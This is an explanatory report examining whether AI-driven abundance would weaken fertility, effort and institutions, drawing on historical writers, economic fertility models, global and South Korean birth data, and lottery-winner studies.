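# Would AI-driven abundance weaken societies' will to reproduce and build?

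## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The claim that prosperity undermines the societies that achieve it is more than two thousand years old. The usual version is that people who grow rich have fewer children, attempt less and let inherited institutions decay. Some writers now extend the claim to what this report calls AI abundance, a condition in which artificial intelligence and robots produce most goods and services so cheaply that people can live well without working. They expect AI abundance to strengthen all three tendencies, perhaps until humanity dwindles or stops mattering. A few suggest that the same thing happened elsewhere in the universe, which would explain why nobody has seen an alien civilization.

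The claim starts partly from a fact that few people dispute. Fertility fell across much of the world during the twentieth century while incomes and women's employment rose, as Hannusch and Yum (2026) recount in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*. Ambition and the health of institutions are much harder to measure, and neither has to change with the birth rate, since a country with few children can still have excellent courts.

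### The chain of claims

The argument has five steps, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Wealth lowers births | Families that receive money, with nothing else about their lives changing, have as many children as before or more; whole groups stay fertile as they prosper |
| Wealth lowers effort | People who come into money go on working, studying and starting things at about the same rate |
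| Wealth weakens institutions | Courts, agencies and public works perform as well in a society after it grows rich as before; or they perform worse for a reason that has little to do with wealth, such as a particular law |
| AI abundance strengthens each effect | Wealth has its effect through something that AI would remove, such as the high price of a parent's time |
| The result is fewer or less relevant humans | Populations level off or recover; or people keep control of the decisions that matter even as their numbers fall |

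The claim about AI depends on why births are low in rich countries. If the reason is that parents lose a lot of money for each hour away from work, a world in which nobody needs a job might have more children, the opposite of what today's rich countries would suggest. If the reason is that comfort itself weakens the wish for a family, more comfort should weaken it further.

"Effort" also needs a careful definition. A lottery winner who leaves a warehouse job to train as a nurse temporarily works fewer paid hours but is hardly less ambitious. Human relevance is the degree to which human numbers, work and decisions still shape what happens. It could shrink even as the population grew if machines took over the work and the decisions, and a much smaller humanity could still remain in charge.

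### Polybius, Ibn Khaldun and Keynes

In the second century BC the Greek historian Polybius wrote, in book 36 of his *Histories*, that all Greece was short of children, and that cities had emptied and the land had stopped yielding, although there had been no continuous wars or epidemics. He blamed "pretentiousness, avarice, and indolence". Men, he said, refused to marry, or married but reared only one or two children so as to leave them rich. If one child then died in war and the other of sickness, the house was left empty. Polybius used the case to show that people don't need to consult an oracle about some misfortunes. They could remedy this one themselves by changing what they strove for, or by passing laws requiring people to rear children.

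The passage is weaker evidence about births than its common English translation suggests. The classicist F. W. Walbank, whose commentary appears in *Shortage of Population* (2019), objects to the translation "low birth-rate". The Greek word means childlessness, and according to Walbank, the causes Polybius had in mind were refusal to marry and the killing of infants. Historians also disagree about the scale of the decline. W. W. Tarn confined it to the cities and thought that slaves, freedmen and foreigners offset the loss, while Michael Rostovtzeff argued against him.

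The fullest early account of decay through luxury is about governments. In *The Muqaddimah* (English edition of 2015), the fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun describes luxury as both the goal of civilization and the start of its corruption. He thought a dynasty rarely outlasts three generations of forty years. The founders come from the desert, used to hardship and bound by "group feeling", the loyalty that makes members of a tribe fight for one another. Their children grow up in ease but remember the founders, and the grandchildren have forgotten desert life and need others to defend them. In his account, luxury also strains the dynasty's finances. As tastes grow more expensive, the ruler has to raise his followers' allowances. Tax revenue does not keep pace, so each time he pays for fewer soldiers, until a neighbour attacks.

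Ibn Khaldun's account of births gives the modern argument much less support. According to *The Muqaddimah*, luxury at first makes a ruling tribe "prolific", and the extra people strengthen the dynasty. Its example is the Arabs, who had some 150,000 tribesmen at the time of the Prophet and the early caliphs. Their later ruler al-Mu'tasim supposedly besieged Amorium with 900,000 men, a number Ibn Khaldun found easy to believe. He describes luxury as a threat to the species only in his chapter on cities, where he blames homosexuality and adultery, which leaves fathers unsure of their children. He gives no figures for this effect. So in his account, births can rise while the causes of institutional decline are already present. Part of the ruin he describes also comes from people no longer being able to afford their habits, which AI abundance would presumably prevent.

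The British economist John Maynard Keynes worried that abundance would leave people without a purpose. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, and that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might by then be solved or nearly so. He thought evolution had fitted people for that struggle, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" without it. He saw the idle rich of his day as an advance guard, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" at living without necessity. Still, he felt sure that people would learn to do better, and he proposed a fifteen-hour week to keep them content in the meantime. He did not worry about too few births. His forecast assumed no important increase in population, and he listed the power to control population among the conditions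 for reaching abundance.

The leisure Keynes predicted did not arrive on schedule. Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls the prediction "far off the mark". That is only mild evidence against the idea that wealth simply makes people idle, because most people in rich countries are rich through their work, and Keynes was asking about people who no longer need to work.

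### How demographers count births

Newspapers usually report fertility as the total fertility rate. Demographers calculate it by adding up the average number of births per woman at each childbearing age in a single year. The sum is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through that year's birth rates at every age. No actual woman does, which matters when people change when they have children. If women start having children at 30 instead of 27, the total fertility rate drops while the change is under way, even if they end up with as many children as their mothers had.

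Completed fertility avoids that distortion. It is the average number of children that women born in a given period have had by the end of their childbearing years. But nobody will know the final figure for women born in 2000 until the 2040s.

The replacement rate is the total fertility rate that keeps a population constant without migration. Where child mortality is low, it is about 2.1. Two children replace two parents, and the extra 0.1 is needed because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. At a total fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is 1.4 / 2.1, or about two thirds, the size of the one before. A thousand people have about 667 children, 444 grandchildren and 296 great-grandchildren. The total population shrinks more slowly at first, because the larger, older generations are still alive. Humanity would dwindle away only if rates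 stayed below replacement indefinitely and almost everywhere, which is a much stronger claim than that rates are low now.

### Children under a budget

Most economic work on why people have as many children as they do goes back to Gary Becker's *An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (1960). Becker proposed to treat children as economists treat cars or houses, as long-lasting goods that people choose within a budget for the satisfaction they give. He granted that the comparison might seem "strained, artificial, and perhaps even immoral". It led him to expect that richer parents would have slightly more children and spend much more on each, as richer families buy a few more cars but mainly better ones.

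Becker's data at first seemed to show the opposite. Among couples surveyed in Indianapolis in 1941, the poorest group had 2.3 children on average and one of the richer groups had 1.5. Becker suspected that poorer couples knew less about contraception and had more children than they wanted. Among only the couples who had planned every birth, the richest had more than twice as many children as the poorest.

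Becker's 1960 paper had little to say about parents' time, which later became central. A simple version of the theory that includes it takes only a few symbols. A parent has T hours available and could earn a wage w in each of them. Every child needs goods costing g and t hours of care. An hour of care is an hour without pay, so the full price of a child is g + wt. If the parent worked every available hour she would earn wT. Add unearned income D, money that comes without work, such as a prize, a dividend or a state payment, and the most she could spend on everything is wT + D. Suppose finally that she devotes a fixed fraction a of that total to children, where a stands for her taste for them. Dividing what she devotes to children by the price of one child gives the number she has:

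n = a(wT + D) / (g + wt)

The wage appears both above and below the line, so a raise has two opposing effects on the number of children. It makes the parent richer, and at unchanged prices richer people buy more of most things, including children, which economists call the income effect. A raise also makes each child more expensive by increasing the opportunity cost of time, which is what a parent gives up, in pay or other activities, by spending time on a child. Unearned income appears only above the line. A parent receives a dividend whether working or caring for a child, so a larger dividend doesn't make children more expensive, and in this version it always means more children.

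A little algebra shows that a higher wage raises n when gT is greater than tD and lowers it when tD is greater. In an invented example, a woman has 40 working years, each child takes four of those years and $100,000 in goods, and a is 0.3. At $50,000 a year and no unearned income, she has 2.0 children, and if her wage doubles she has 2.4. With $2 million in unearned income over her lifetime, she has 4.0 children at the lower wage and 3.6 at the higher one. The number falls in the second case because doubling her wage raises her lifetime budget by only half but raises the cost of a child, including lost pay, by two-thirds.

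Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), in *Fertility Theories*, examined which such models can reproduce the observed pattern of richer families having fewer children. With these simple preferences, a higher wage never lowers births if parents have no unearned income, but it does if they have some and raising children takes only time, not money. They doubt that this explains much for ordinary families, few of whom have large unearned incomes, though they note that economists often use unearned income, D, to represent a husband's earnings and w to represent his wife's wage. A negative link also appears if parents readily swap children for other pleasures when the price of children changes. Almost every theory that reproduces the pattern needs the assumption that children take up their own parents' time.

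The prediction that unearned income pushes births upward needs checking, because it faces a serious complication. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, pointed out that the price of one more child depends on how much parents spend on each. Parents who come into money may decide on private schools and a bedroom apiece. A third child then costs more than before, and they may stop at two, although the money alone gave them no reason to want fewer. In the formula, D has raised g. Polybius's Greeks, who reared one or two heirs to leave them rich, fit this description rather well.

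The formula also helps separate two causes of falling births that talk of a "will to reproduce" conflates. If births fall because higher wages mean parents give up more income for time spent with children, *a* has not changed, and people want children as much as before. The moralists claim that wealth lowers *a* itself. Both would produce the same fall in births, but they point to different futures under AI.

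### Why rich and poor countries are a poor test

Rich countries generally have fewer children than poor ones, but this provides very little evidence about what more D would do. A rich country is mostly one where an hour of work pays well, so comparing it with a poor one compares a high w with a low w. A higher w brings both an income effect and a higher opportunity cost of time, and the comparison doesn't separate them.

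Rich and poor countries differ in more than income. In poor countries more children die young, so parents need more births to have the family they want. Hannusch and Yum add that better child survival lowers births in the basic model but leaves the number of surviving children unchanged, so it cannot account for the whole decline. Where there are no pensions, grown children support their parents, so a state pension removes one reason to have children. Contraception, schooling and women's job prospects vary too. Any of these differences could lower births in a country that happened to be getting rich.

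Causation may also run from births to income. People who want large families may spend less time training for a career and so earn less. Jones and colleagues show this in a model where people differ only in how much they like children. A fall in births can also raise a country's economic growth for some decades, because each worker has fewer dependants to support.

Fertility does not always fall as income rises. Jones and colleagues reproduce figures showing that completed fertility among American wives fell from 5.59 children for those born in 1826–1830 to 1.80 for those born in 1956–1960, while husbands' average income rose about thirteenfold. Yet wives born in 1926–1930 had more children than those born twenty years earlier (3.11 against 2.30), although their husbands earned nearly 50% more. In farming societies, richer families often had more children than poorer ones, and Hannusch and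 Yum report that the negative link between income and births no longer holds everywhere in the developed world.

A better test would change D without changing wages, schools or contraception. It would measure the wealth elasticity of fertility, the percentage change in births that follows a one percent change in wealth. Lottery prizes come close to providing this measure because chance decides which players win.

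## Falling births worldwide and the extreme case of South Korea

A theory that attributes falling births to prosperity also has to explain why they have fallen in almost every country. Lottery prizes can't explain this, because they only show how money affects individual families.

The world's total fertility rate is about 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' 2024 revision, which is still current. The economic historian Claudia Goldin (2025) reports in *The Downside of Fertility* that more than half of the 193 UN member states, home to two-thirds of the world's people, have rates below 2.1. Of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only Israel was above 2.1 in 2023, and 23 were below 1.5.

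The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. They put the worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.2 than the usual 2.1, because child mortality is higher in poor countries and some countries have unusually many boys among their newborns. They also think the UN overestimates fertility. The UN's central projection for 2026 is 2.23, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, but recent birth counts from Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines were lower than the UN had assumed. With newer data, the two economists get 2.19 at most. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports their finding that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent.

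A difference of a hundredth of a child is far too small to date the crossing, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge. Fernández-Villaverde has himself given different dates. He told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the likely year was 2023, but in *The Luxury of Children* (2026) he gives 2025. The direction matters more than the year. He and Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. The total keeps growing until the peak because of the large generations born earlier.

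*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that learns only from countries' past fertility and does not assume that low rates eventually recover. Over the next fifteen years, it forecasts more populations with fertility below 1.5 births per woman than the UN does, but fewer below 1.3 than the Global Burden of Disease project, another large forecasting effort.

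### Falling trends in 219 countries

The finding that matters most for the argument about wealth concerns where births are falling. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick took fertility rates for 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a single-factor model, a statistical method for separating what many series have in common from what is peculiar to each. In outline, such a model looks like this:

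fertility in country i in year t = b(i) × C(t) + T(i, t) + noise

C(t) is one curve shared by the whole world, and b(i) measures how strongly country i responds to it. T(i, t) is the country's own trend, and the noise is whatever remains.

The shared curve, which describes only the common movement left after accounting for each country's own trend, peaked in 1978. World fertility did not peak that year. On Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, the economist Tyler Cowen said the 1978 peak made him think of birth control, whose practical availability spread slowly. Most of today's decline in births comes from the countries' own trends rather than the shared curve. Of the 236 trends, 219 slope downward, and none of those is levelling off.

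The model's result counts against a single worldwide shock that hit every country at the same moment, but it doesn't show that each country has its own local reason for having fewer children. If the same cause reached Italy in 1975, Thailand in 1990 and Colombia in 2010, it would appear in the model as three separate national trends, because the countries did not move together in the same years. A shared cause that arrived at different times is also easier to believe than a coincidence of 219 unrelated causes.

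"Not one levelling off" also needs careful reading, because a fertility rate cannot fall below zero, so every decline must eventually flatten. The model describes the trend up to 2023 and has no mechanism for predicting the level at which the decline will stop.

### Why this damages a simple wealth explanation

Wealth does not seem to be what lowers births, since several poorer countries have lower fertility than the United States. In 2025 the total fertility rate was roughly 1.6 in the United States, about 1.5 in Mexico and Brazil, 1.35 in Iran, and 1.01 in Colombia. Thailand's rate was 0.87, the same as in Singapore, which is far richer. Within countries, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that poorer and less educated women account for much of the recent fall.

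That last point is weaker than it appears, because poorer women used to have more children and so had further to fall. Even a steep decline can leave them with larger families than richer women. The comparison between countries does not have this problem, because fertility in Thailand and Colombia has fallen below the US level.

*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) finds only a weak link between how much a country's income per head grew over the past sixty years and how far its births fell. This counts against the argument that Thais are much richer than their grandparents and that a modest level of comfort may be enough to lower births. Gains in schooling and child survival were also only weakly linked to the decline. All three factors explain differences between countries at a given moment better than they explain changes within them. Fernández-Villaverde and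 Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, add that countries began their long fall in births at very different income levels, especially in the late twentieth century, and that the latecomers went through it much faster.

Wealth could still help explain falling births in poorer countries if affluence created a way of life in a few countries and the rest are copying it on lower incomes. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, cite research on Brazil which found that television serials showing small families reduced births among viewers. But then the direct cause of lower births would be the way of life, and a society could in principle be rich without it.

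### The modernity conjecture

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern of falling births. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. House prices have an ambiguous effect, since a rise makes owners richer and tenants poorer. That leaves changed preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". They also offer their own conjecture, which they call modernity itself.

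They define modernity as a society organised around large institutions and formal credentials. A third child is expensive in such a society because each child needs long schooling to get a decent place in it. Remaining childless has few drawbacks, since a person without children can still have a career, a pension and a respectable position. They also point to a mismatch between women's position outside the home and men's position inside it. All of these conditions have reached low-income countries, and they argue that low fertility has too.

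Part of their argument is arithmetical. An average of 1.8 children per woman comes from a mix of family sizes, and small shifts in that mix change the average. Suppose that out of 100 women, 12 have no children, 20 have one, 48 have two, 16 have three and 4 have four. The average is 1.8. If instead 25 have none, 28 have one, 39 have two and 8 have three, the average is 1.3. Two is still the most common number, and a visitor to the second society might not notice much difference.

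The two economists say it takes very little for fertility to fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman. That is true of each woman's decision, but something still has to change the decisions of many women across a country. At the lower rate, a hundred women have fifty fewer children, as if half of them had each stopped one child earlier.

Their claim that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to the replacement rate of 2.1 is more convincing, although fertility could settle there by chance. A wheat shortage raises the price of wheat, so farmers plant more, but a shortage of children raises no price that would reward parents for having another. A couple deciding whether to have a third child also has no reason to care what the replacement rate is.

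Some evidence fits half of the conjecture. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell et al., 2026) compares women born in the mid-1950s with women born in the mid-1970s. It finds that completed fertility fell mainly because mothers had fewer children each, and less because of childlessness. This fits the claim that a third child is expensive, but gives less support to the claim that childlessness has few drawbacks. Women born later may behave differently.

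A larger difficulty is that modernity arrives together with schooling, cities, contraception, pensions and women's employment. Because it is present almost everywhere, it can explain why births fell almost everywhere, but not why they fell so much further in some places than in others. Northern Europe is at least as modern as Latin America, yet Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to hold near 1.5 children per woman in Northern Europe, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and stay near 1 in East Asia. They explain those differences by how fairly couples share work at home and how harsh the school system is. These factors provide most of the explanation, and a society might be able to change them, unlike modernity as a whole.

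### Shifting priorities

Kearney and Levine, two American economists, reach a similar conclusion about rich countries by following groups of women by year of birth, so that they do not mistake postponed births for forgone ones. American women born in 1973–1977 ended up with 2.21 children on average. Each later group has had fewer than the one before it by the same age, and the gaps are now so wide that Kearney and Levine doubt later births can close them. Their longer paper, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), reports that childlessness is rising and completed fertility is falling from one generation to the next across the rich world.

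A temporary recession or a change in childcare fees doesn't explain that pattern very well. Kearney and Levine instead propose "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to how young adults plan their lives. Travel, hobbies, careers and online entertainment now compete with it, and having childless friends makes it easier to have no children. They treat this as a broader kind of opportunity cost, in which parents give up free evenings and spontaneity as well as wages.

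One explanation for low birth rates is that wealth gives people more pleasant things to do, each of which makes having a child a little less attractive by comparison. Of the modern explanations, this is the closest to the old complaint about luxury. If it is the main reason births are low, AI abundance could easily reduce them further.

Their best-known piece of evidence is a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, in which 71 percent of American adults said that a career they enjoyed was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life. Only 26 percent said that of having children, and 24 percent of having a lot of money. Ranking a career that far above children may reflect weak family ambitions, but it doesn't suggest idleness. A single survey also cannot show that attitudes have changed, because researchers would need to ask the same question at two different times.

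*Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) uses two international surveys, each carried out twice about ten years apart. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of children people called ideal fell from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period, the share who intended to have a child within three years fell by a quarter, from 28 to 21 percent. The economists then split each decline among many attitudes. Roughly, an attitude accounts for a large part of the decline if it is closely associated with wanting children and changed a lot over the decade.

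Three attitudes stood out. More people thought that children interfere with their parents' freedom. More approved of mothers of young children having jobs, which mattered most among graduates. Fewer believed that a woman or a man needs children to lead a fulfilled life. This last belief changed the most and contributed the most to the fall in intended births, above all among less educated women.

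This looks like the fall in *a*, the taste for children, that the moralists predicted, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, people who have already decided against children, or failed to find a partner, may come to believe that nobody needs children, so the belief could be a result of childlessness rather than its cause. Second, the family size people call ideal is still above two children, well over what people in these countries have. Most of the difference between 2.31 and rich countries' birth rates comes from people having fewer children than they call ideal.

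Cash narrows that gap a little. Kearney and Levine cite a review of about two dozen studies in which payments worth 10 percent of a household's budget raised births by between 0.5 and 4.1 percent. For an American household, such a payment would be about $8,500, and at best it would raise the national fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.69 births per woman. Because governments tie these payments to having a child, they lower the cost of a child as well as making parents richer, so the studies don't isolate the effect of income. But nothing in them suggests that extra money makes people want fewer children.

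### Where richer people have more children

Among rich countries today, the richer ones often have more children, and economists describe the relationship between income and births across all countries as a U or a backward J. Goldin (2024), in *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, explains this shape through women's employment. In poor countries, few women work for pay and births are high. As an economy grows, women take jobs and births fall. In some countries, men then do more housework and childcare, which lets women hold jobs without having even fewer children. In others, men change little, and both births and women's employment end up lower. Sweden and the United States therefore have more children per woman than Greece and South Korea. Goldin also cites research that found higher-income families in South Korea tended to have more children.

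Fernández-Villaverde takes the reversal as a sign that children have gone from an economic necessity to a luxury. The reversal does not prove that money raises births, just as the older negative pattern did not prove that money lowers them. Rich couples may have more children because their marriages are more stable or because they find it easier to buy a home. But the reversal does show that greater wealth does not always come with fewer children.

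### South Korea's path to 0.72 and back to 0.90

People who argue that modern prosperity is incompatible with having children usually cite South Korea. The figures below for income per head are in constant dollars and come from Goldin.

| Period | Total fertility rate | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | about 6 | $1,400 |
| About 1980 | about 3 | $6,000 |
| About 2005 | just above 1 | $27,000 |
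| 2023 | 0.72 | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.90 | |

South Korea's fertility rate halved before 1980, while income was still less than a quarter of its 2005 level. The average family came to have five fewer children, and roughly three-fifths of that decline happened before the country was rich.

South Korea's births have recovered since their 2023 low faster than almost anyone expected. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, up 14.3 percent from a year earlier and the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981. Births have risen for 27 months in a row, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) gives a fertility rate of 0.95 for September.

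South Korea's statistics ministry attributes the rise in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes towards having children. The larger number of people in their thirties explains why there are more babies, but not why the rate per woman has risen. The increase in marriages explains more, since few South Koreans have children outside marriage.

Some of the rise is probably women having children they had put off. The birth rate in September rose about 11 percent among women aged 30 to 34 and about 15 percent among those aged 35 to 39, according to the Korean-language report *1~9월 출생아 14.3% 늘어 역대 최대…서울·경기 주도* (김, 2026). Women in their thirties now account for four-fifths of the total fertility rate. If the rise is mostly postponed births, it will fade once these women have had them. Marriages rose 3.4 percent over the first nine months. They fell 11.7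 percent in September, but that month is a poor guide because a long public holiday left fewer days for registering marriages and the previous September had been unusually busy.

Even if South Korea's fertility rate stays at 0.90, each generation will be about 43 percent of the size of the one before. Deaths still exceeded births by nearly 49,000 between January and September. But the rate has risen by a quarter in three years without the country becoming poorer, which suggests that the decline is not irreversible.

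### Nearly half without children

Period childlessness is the share of women who would never have a child if they lived through current first-birth rates at every age. For South Korea it is about 45 percent. The latest data produce a similar figure. First children made up 63.4 percent of births in September, and applying that share to the third-quarter fertility rate of 0.90 gives 0.57 first births per woman, which would leave 43 percent of women childless.

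By the same calculation, the women who did become mothers would have about 1.6 children each, close to the fertility rate for all American women. Much of South Korea's shortfall therefore comes from women who never start a family, whereas in the Latin American countries that Onofri and colleagues studied, mothers having smaller families drove the decline.

Postponed births distort this figure just as they distort the total fertility rate, so it may exaggerate how many women will stay childless. Childlessness is far less common among South Korean women who have already reached their late forties. Whether anything like 45 percent of today's thirty-year-old women will stay childless depends on how many are only postponing having children.

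### An economy that outran the family

Goldin has the most developed explanation of why South Korea's birth rate fell so far. She compares two groups of six countries. Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States grew fairly steadily through the twentieth century. Greece, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Portugal and Spain stagnated until about the 1950s and then grew extremely fast. In the 1970s the second group generally had higher birth rates than the first, but by the mid-1980s its rates were lower, and they have stayed lower since.

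Her explanation is that incomes can change in twenty years but ideas about who does the laundry take longer. In her model every person carries two wishes about family size, one inherited from the parents' generation and one formed at age 20 by current conditions. Men give the inherited wish more weight, because the traditional household suits them better. She assumes that higher income lowers the number of children people want. The ratio of the number men want to the number women want is then

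men's wish / women's wish = (y₂₀ / y₀)^(δ × (α_m − α_f))

Here y₀ is income per head in the parents' generation and y₂₀ is income per head when the children reach 20. The α's are the weights that men and women give to tradition, and δ measures how strongly income lowers the wish for children. If income doesn't grow, the ratio is 1 and couples agree. With invented values of 0.5 for δ and 0.4 for the difference in weights, men want 8 percent more children than women do if income grows by half. If income grows to 4.5 times its starting level, as South Korea's did between about 1980 and 2005, men want 35 percent more.

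When a husband wants more children than his wife does, the more housework he shares, the closer the couple comes to having the number he wants. If he does almost none, the burden of raising each child falls on his wife, and they have the smaller number she wants.

South Korea fits this pattern closely. The parents of a boy born around 1980 grew up as the country urbanized, with the rural share of the population falling from 72 to 43 percent between 1960 and 1980. They raised him to expect a traditional marriage, but the women he might marry were increasingly educated and employed. Between 1995 and 2005, the share of women aged 25 to 34 with some higher education rose from 24 to 51 percent, and employment among women in their late twenties rose from 48 to 68 percent. South Korean women still do 2.8 hours more unpaid housework a day than men, according to Asia News Network's *Nobel economist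 links South Korea's birth rate crisis to women's housework burden*. In Sweden the gap is 0.8 hours.

A second model, in Goldin's 2025 paper, concerns women who may never marry or have children. An educated woman can keep her well-paid job after a birth only if the father does his share, and she doesn't know whether he will until the child arrives. The fewer reliable fathers there are, the riskier a child becomes for a woman with a career. This model fits South Korea's high childlessness better than one in which spouses disagree over a third child.

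The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not decisive. The link between housework gaps and fertility holds in a larger sample of 20 countries too, but the fast-growing countries also differ from the others in religion and family traditions. Fernández and colleagues found that changes in the division of housework contributed little to the recent fall in people's desire for children. The two results are compatible if housework explains why fertility is lower in South Korea than in Sweden and changing beliefs explain why it has been falling in both. Goldin also assumes that rising income lowers births, so her model explains only why sudden growth lowers them more than gradual growth does.

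If South Korea's birth rate is so low because its economy grew so fast, the problem should ease as sons grow up with working mothers and stop expecting their wives to take the traditional role at home. But AI-driven abundance might bring the problem back, since it could change how people live even faster than South Korea's boom did.

### Long hours, private lessons and expensive flats

South Koreans work some of the longest hours in the OECD. In the simple formula, a parent gives up one hour's pay for each hour with a child, but many demanding jobs aren't available with shorter hours. Goldin calls jobs "greedy" when they pay disproportionately well for evenings, weekends and overtime. A parent who has to leave work at six may lose the promotion as well as the evening's pay, which makes a child far more expensive than in the simple formula.

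Education adds to the cost of raising children. About four in five South Korean schoolchildren take private lessons, largely to compete for places at good universities. Goldin cites work by Kim and Tertilt that describes this as a possible rat race. The best universities have a fixed number of places, so when one family pays for more tutoring, others have to pay more just to keep their children's position. Parents who can afford to do this for only one child stop at one, much as Becker and Lewis would predict. This also helps to explain why richer South Korean families, who can afford tutoring for a second child, have more children. Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum (2026), in *Low Fertility Around the World*, treat expectations about education as one of several social norms that hold births down, and review evidence that people's fertility choices influence those of relatives and colleagues.

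The effect of housing is less clear. Kearney and Levine found that in the United States in the 2000s, a $10,000 rise in home prices was associated with 5 percent more births among homeowners and 2.4 percent fewer among non-owners. Most young South Koreans do not own homes, and Goldin lists housing costs among the causes of low fertility in Asia. Yet Seoul, the most expensive city in the country, had the fastest growth in births of any region in 2026, at 17.3 percent over nine months. Expensive housing evidently did not prevent the recovery, though young couples moving to the capital may account for part of the increase.

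### Few children in a hard-working country

South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, but it shows little sign of a general loss of drive. It went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime. Its companies build ships, memory chips and nuclear reactors for much of the world, and its teenagers study late into the night. This makes it a strong counterexample to Polybius's claim that indolence causes childlessness.

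In South Korea, ambition and raising children seem to compete for people's time and money. Polybius's other charge, avarice, fits better, though parents there spend the money on tutors instead of saving it for their heirs.

Whether AI abundance would raise South Korea's birth rate by making work unnecessary depends on what South Koreans are competing for. If parents limit their families because they need two salaries and fear that a badly educated child will be poor, cheap goods and a guaranteed living would remove much of the pressure. If they want their child to rank above other people's children, the pressure would remain, because robots can build more flats but cannot increase the share of students who rank near the top.

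## Lottery winners, dividends and a basic-income trial

South Korea's wealth arrived together with private tutoring, demanding jobs and new ideas about marriage, so we cannot tell from its history what effect money has alone. Lottery prizes, dividends and experimental grants are better evidence of that effect because they raise unearned income (D in the formula for family size) without changing the wage (w).

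Winners may still be unusual, since people who buy more tickets win more often. A careful study therefore compares players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts.

### Births after lottery wins

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, did this with three Swedish lotteries. In one, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same sex and similar age who held the same number of tickets that month. In another, a scratch-card game called Triss, winners go on television to draw their prize, so the researchers could compare those who drew large sums with those who drew small ones. The third gives prizes to holders of certain savings accounts. The sample has about 88,000 observations of players aged 18 to 44, and government registers recorded their marriages and children for up to ten years afterwards. The players had 1.2 children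 on average when they won, the same as other Swedes of their age, though slightly fewer had been to college.

The calculation behind the results is simple in outline:

children born within t years = β(t) × prize + group + personal characteristics + noise

"Group" is the set of players who had the same chance of each prize, and β(t) is the number of extra children per million kronor won. A million kronor is about $140,000, or more than five years' disposable income for the median Swedish adult.

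Ten years after winning, men had 0.056 more children per million kronor won, an increase of 13.6 percent. That is about one extra child for every 18 men who each won a million kronor, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to twice that. For women the estimates were positive but smaller, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data also don't establish that men and women respond differently. The gap between them was widest among winners over 35, an age when many women find it harder to conceive, so biology may explain part of it.

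Cesarini and colleagues estimate that increased marriage accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the men's additional children. Each million kronor made an unmarried man 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years, and the effect seems to have been concentrated among men with below-median incomes.

Taiwan provides stronger evidence. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2022) used tax records to follow 1,218 households that won more than a million Taiwan dollars, about US$33,000, in a single year. It compared changes in these households with changes in 583,056 households that won only small prizes. Six years after the win, the big winners had 0.066 more children per household than they would otherwise have had, a 21 percent increase relative to the 0.32 children that small winners had over the same period.

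Almost all of the increase came from households that had no children when they won. Winning hardly changed how many more children existing parents had, which fits Becker and Lewis's argument that richer parents tend to spend more on each child. The effect was stronger among households with low incomes or no liquid savings, and single winners married sooner. Births rose among winners over 35 as well as among younger ones, which suggests that the money did more than bring forward births that would have happened anyway.

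These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that comfort weakens the wish to start a family. People who had not started one responded most. The average big prize was worth about US$660,000, and most of the effect came from prizes above US$330,000, roughly what researchers estimate it costs to raise a child.

American winners responded less. Bulman, Goodman and Isen, whose study of state lotteries Cesarini and colleagues review, found slightly more births soon after a win but no more in total after five years. The Americans apparently had the same number of children a little earlier. Cesarini and colleagues put the three countries on a common scale:

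| Lottery players | Extra children per 100 winners, for each $100,000 won, after five years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.11 | 0.90 |
| Taiwan | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| United States | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| All three combined | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The economists combined the three estimates by weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. More precise estimates therefore count for more, with Taiwan getting about half the weight and Sweden a tenth. The combined estimate is 0.0095 extra children per $100,000 in prizes, or about one additional child within five years for every $10.5 million.

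This average assumes that the effect is the same in all three countries. It may not be, because their results differ somewhat more than chance alone would usually produce. Tsai and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of Swedish lottery players also found little effect on births. The safest reading is that unearned income raises births slightly, or perhaps not at all in some places. None of the three studies found that it lowers them.

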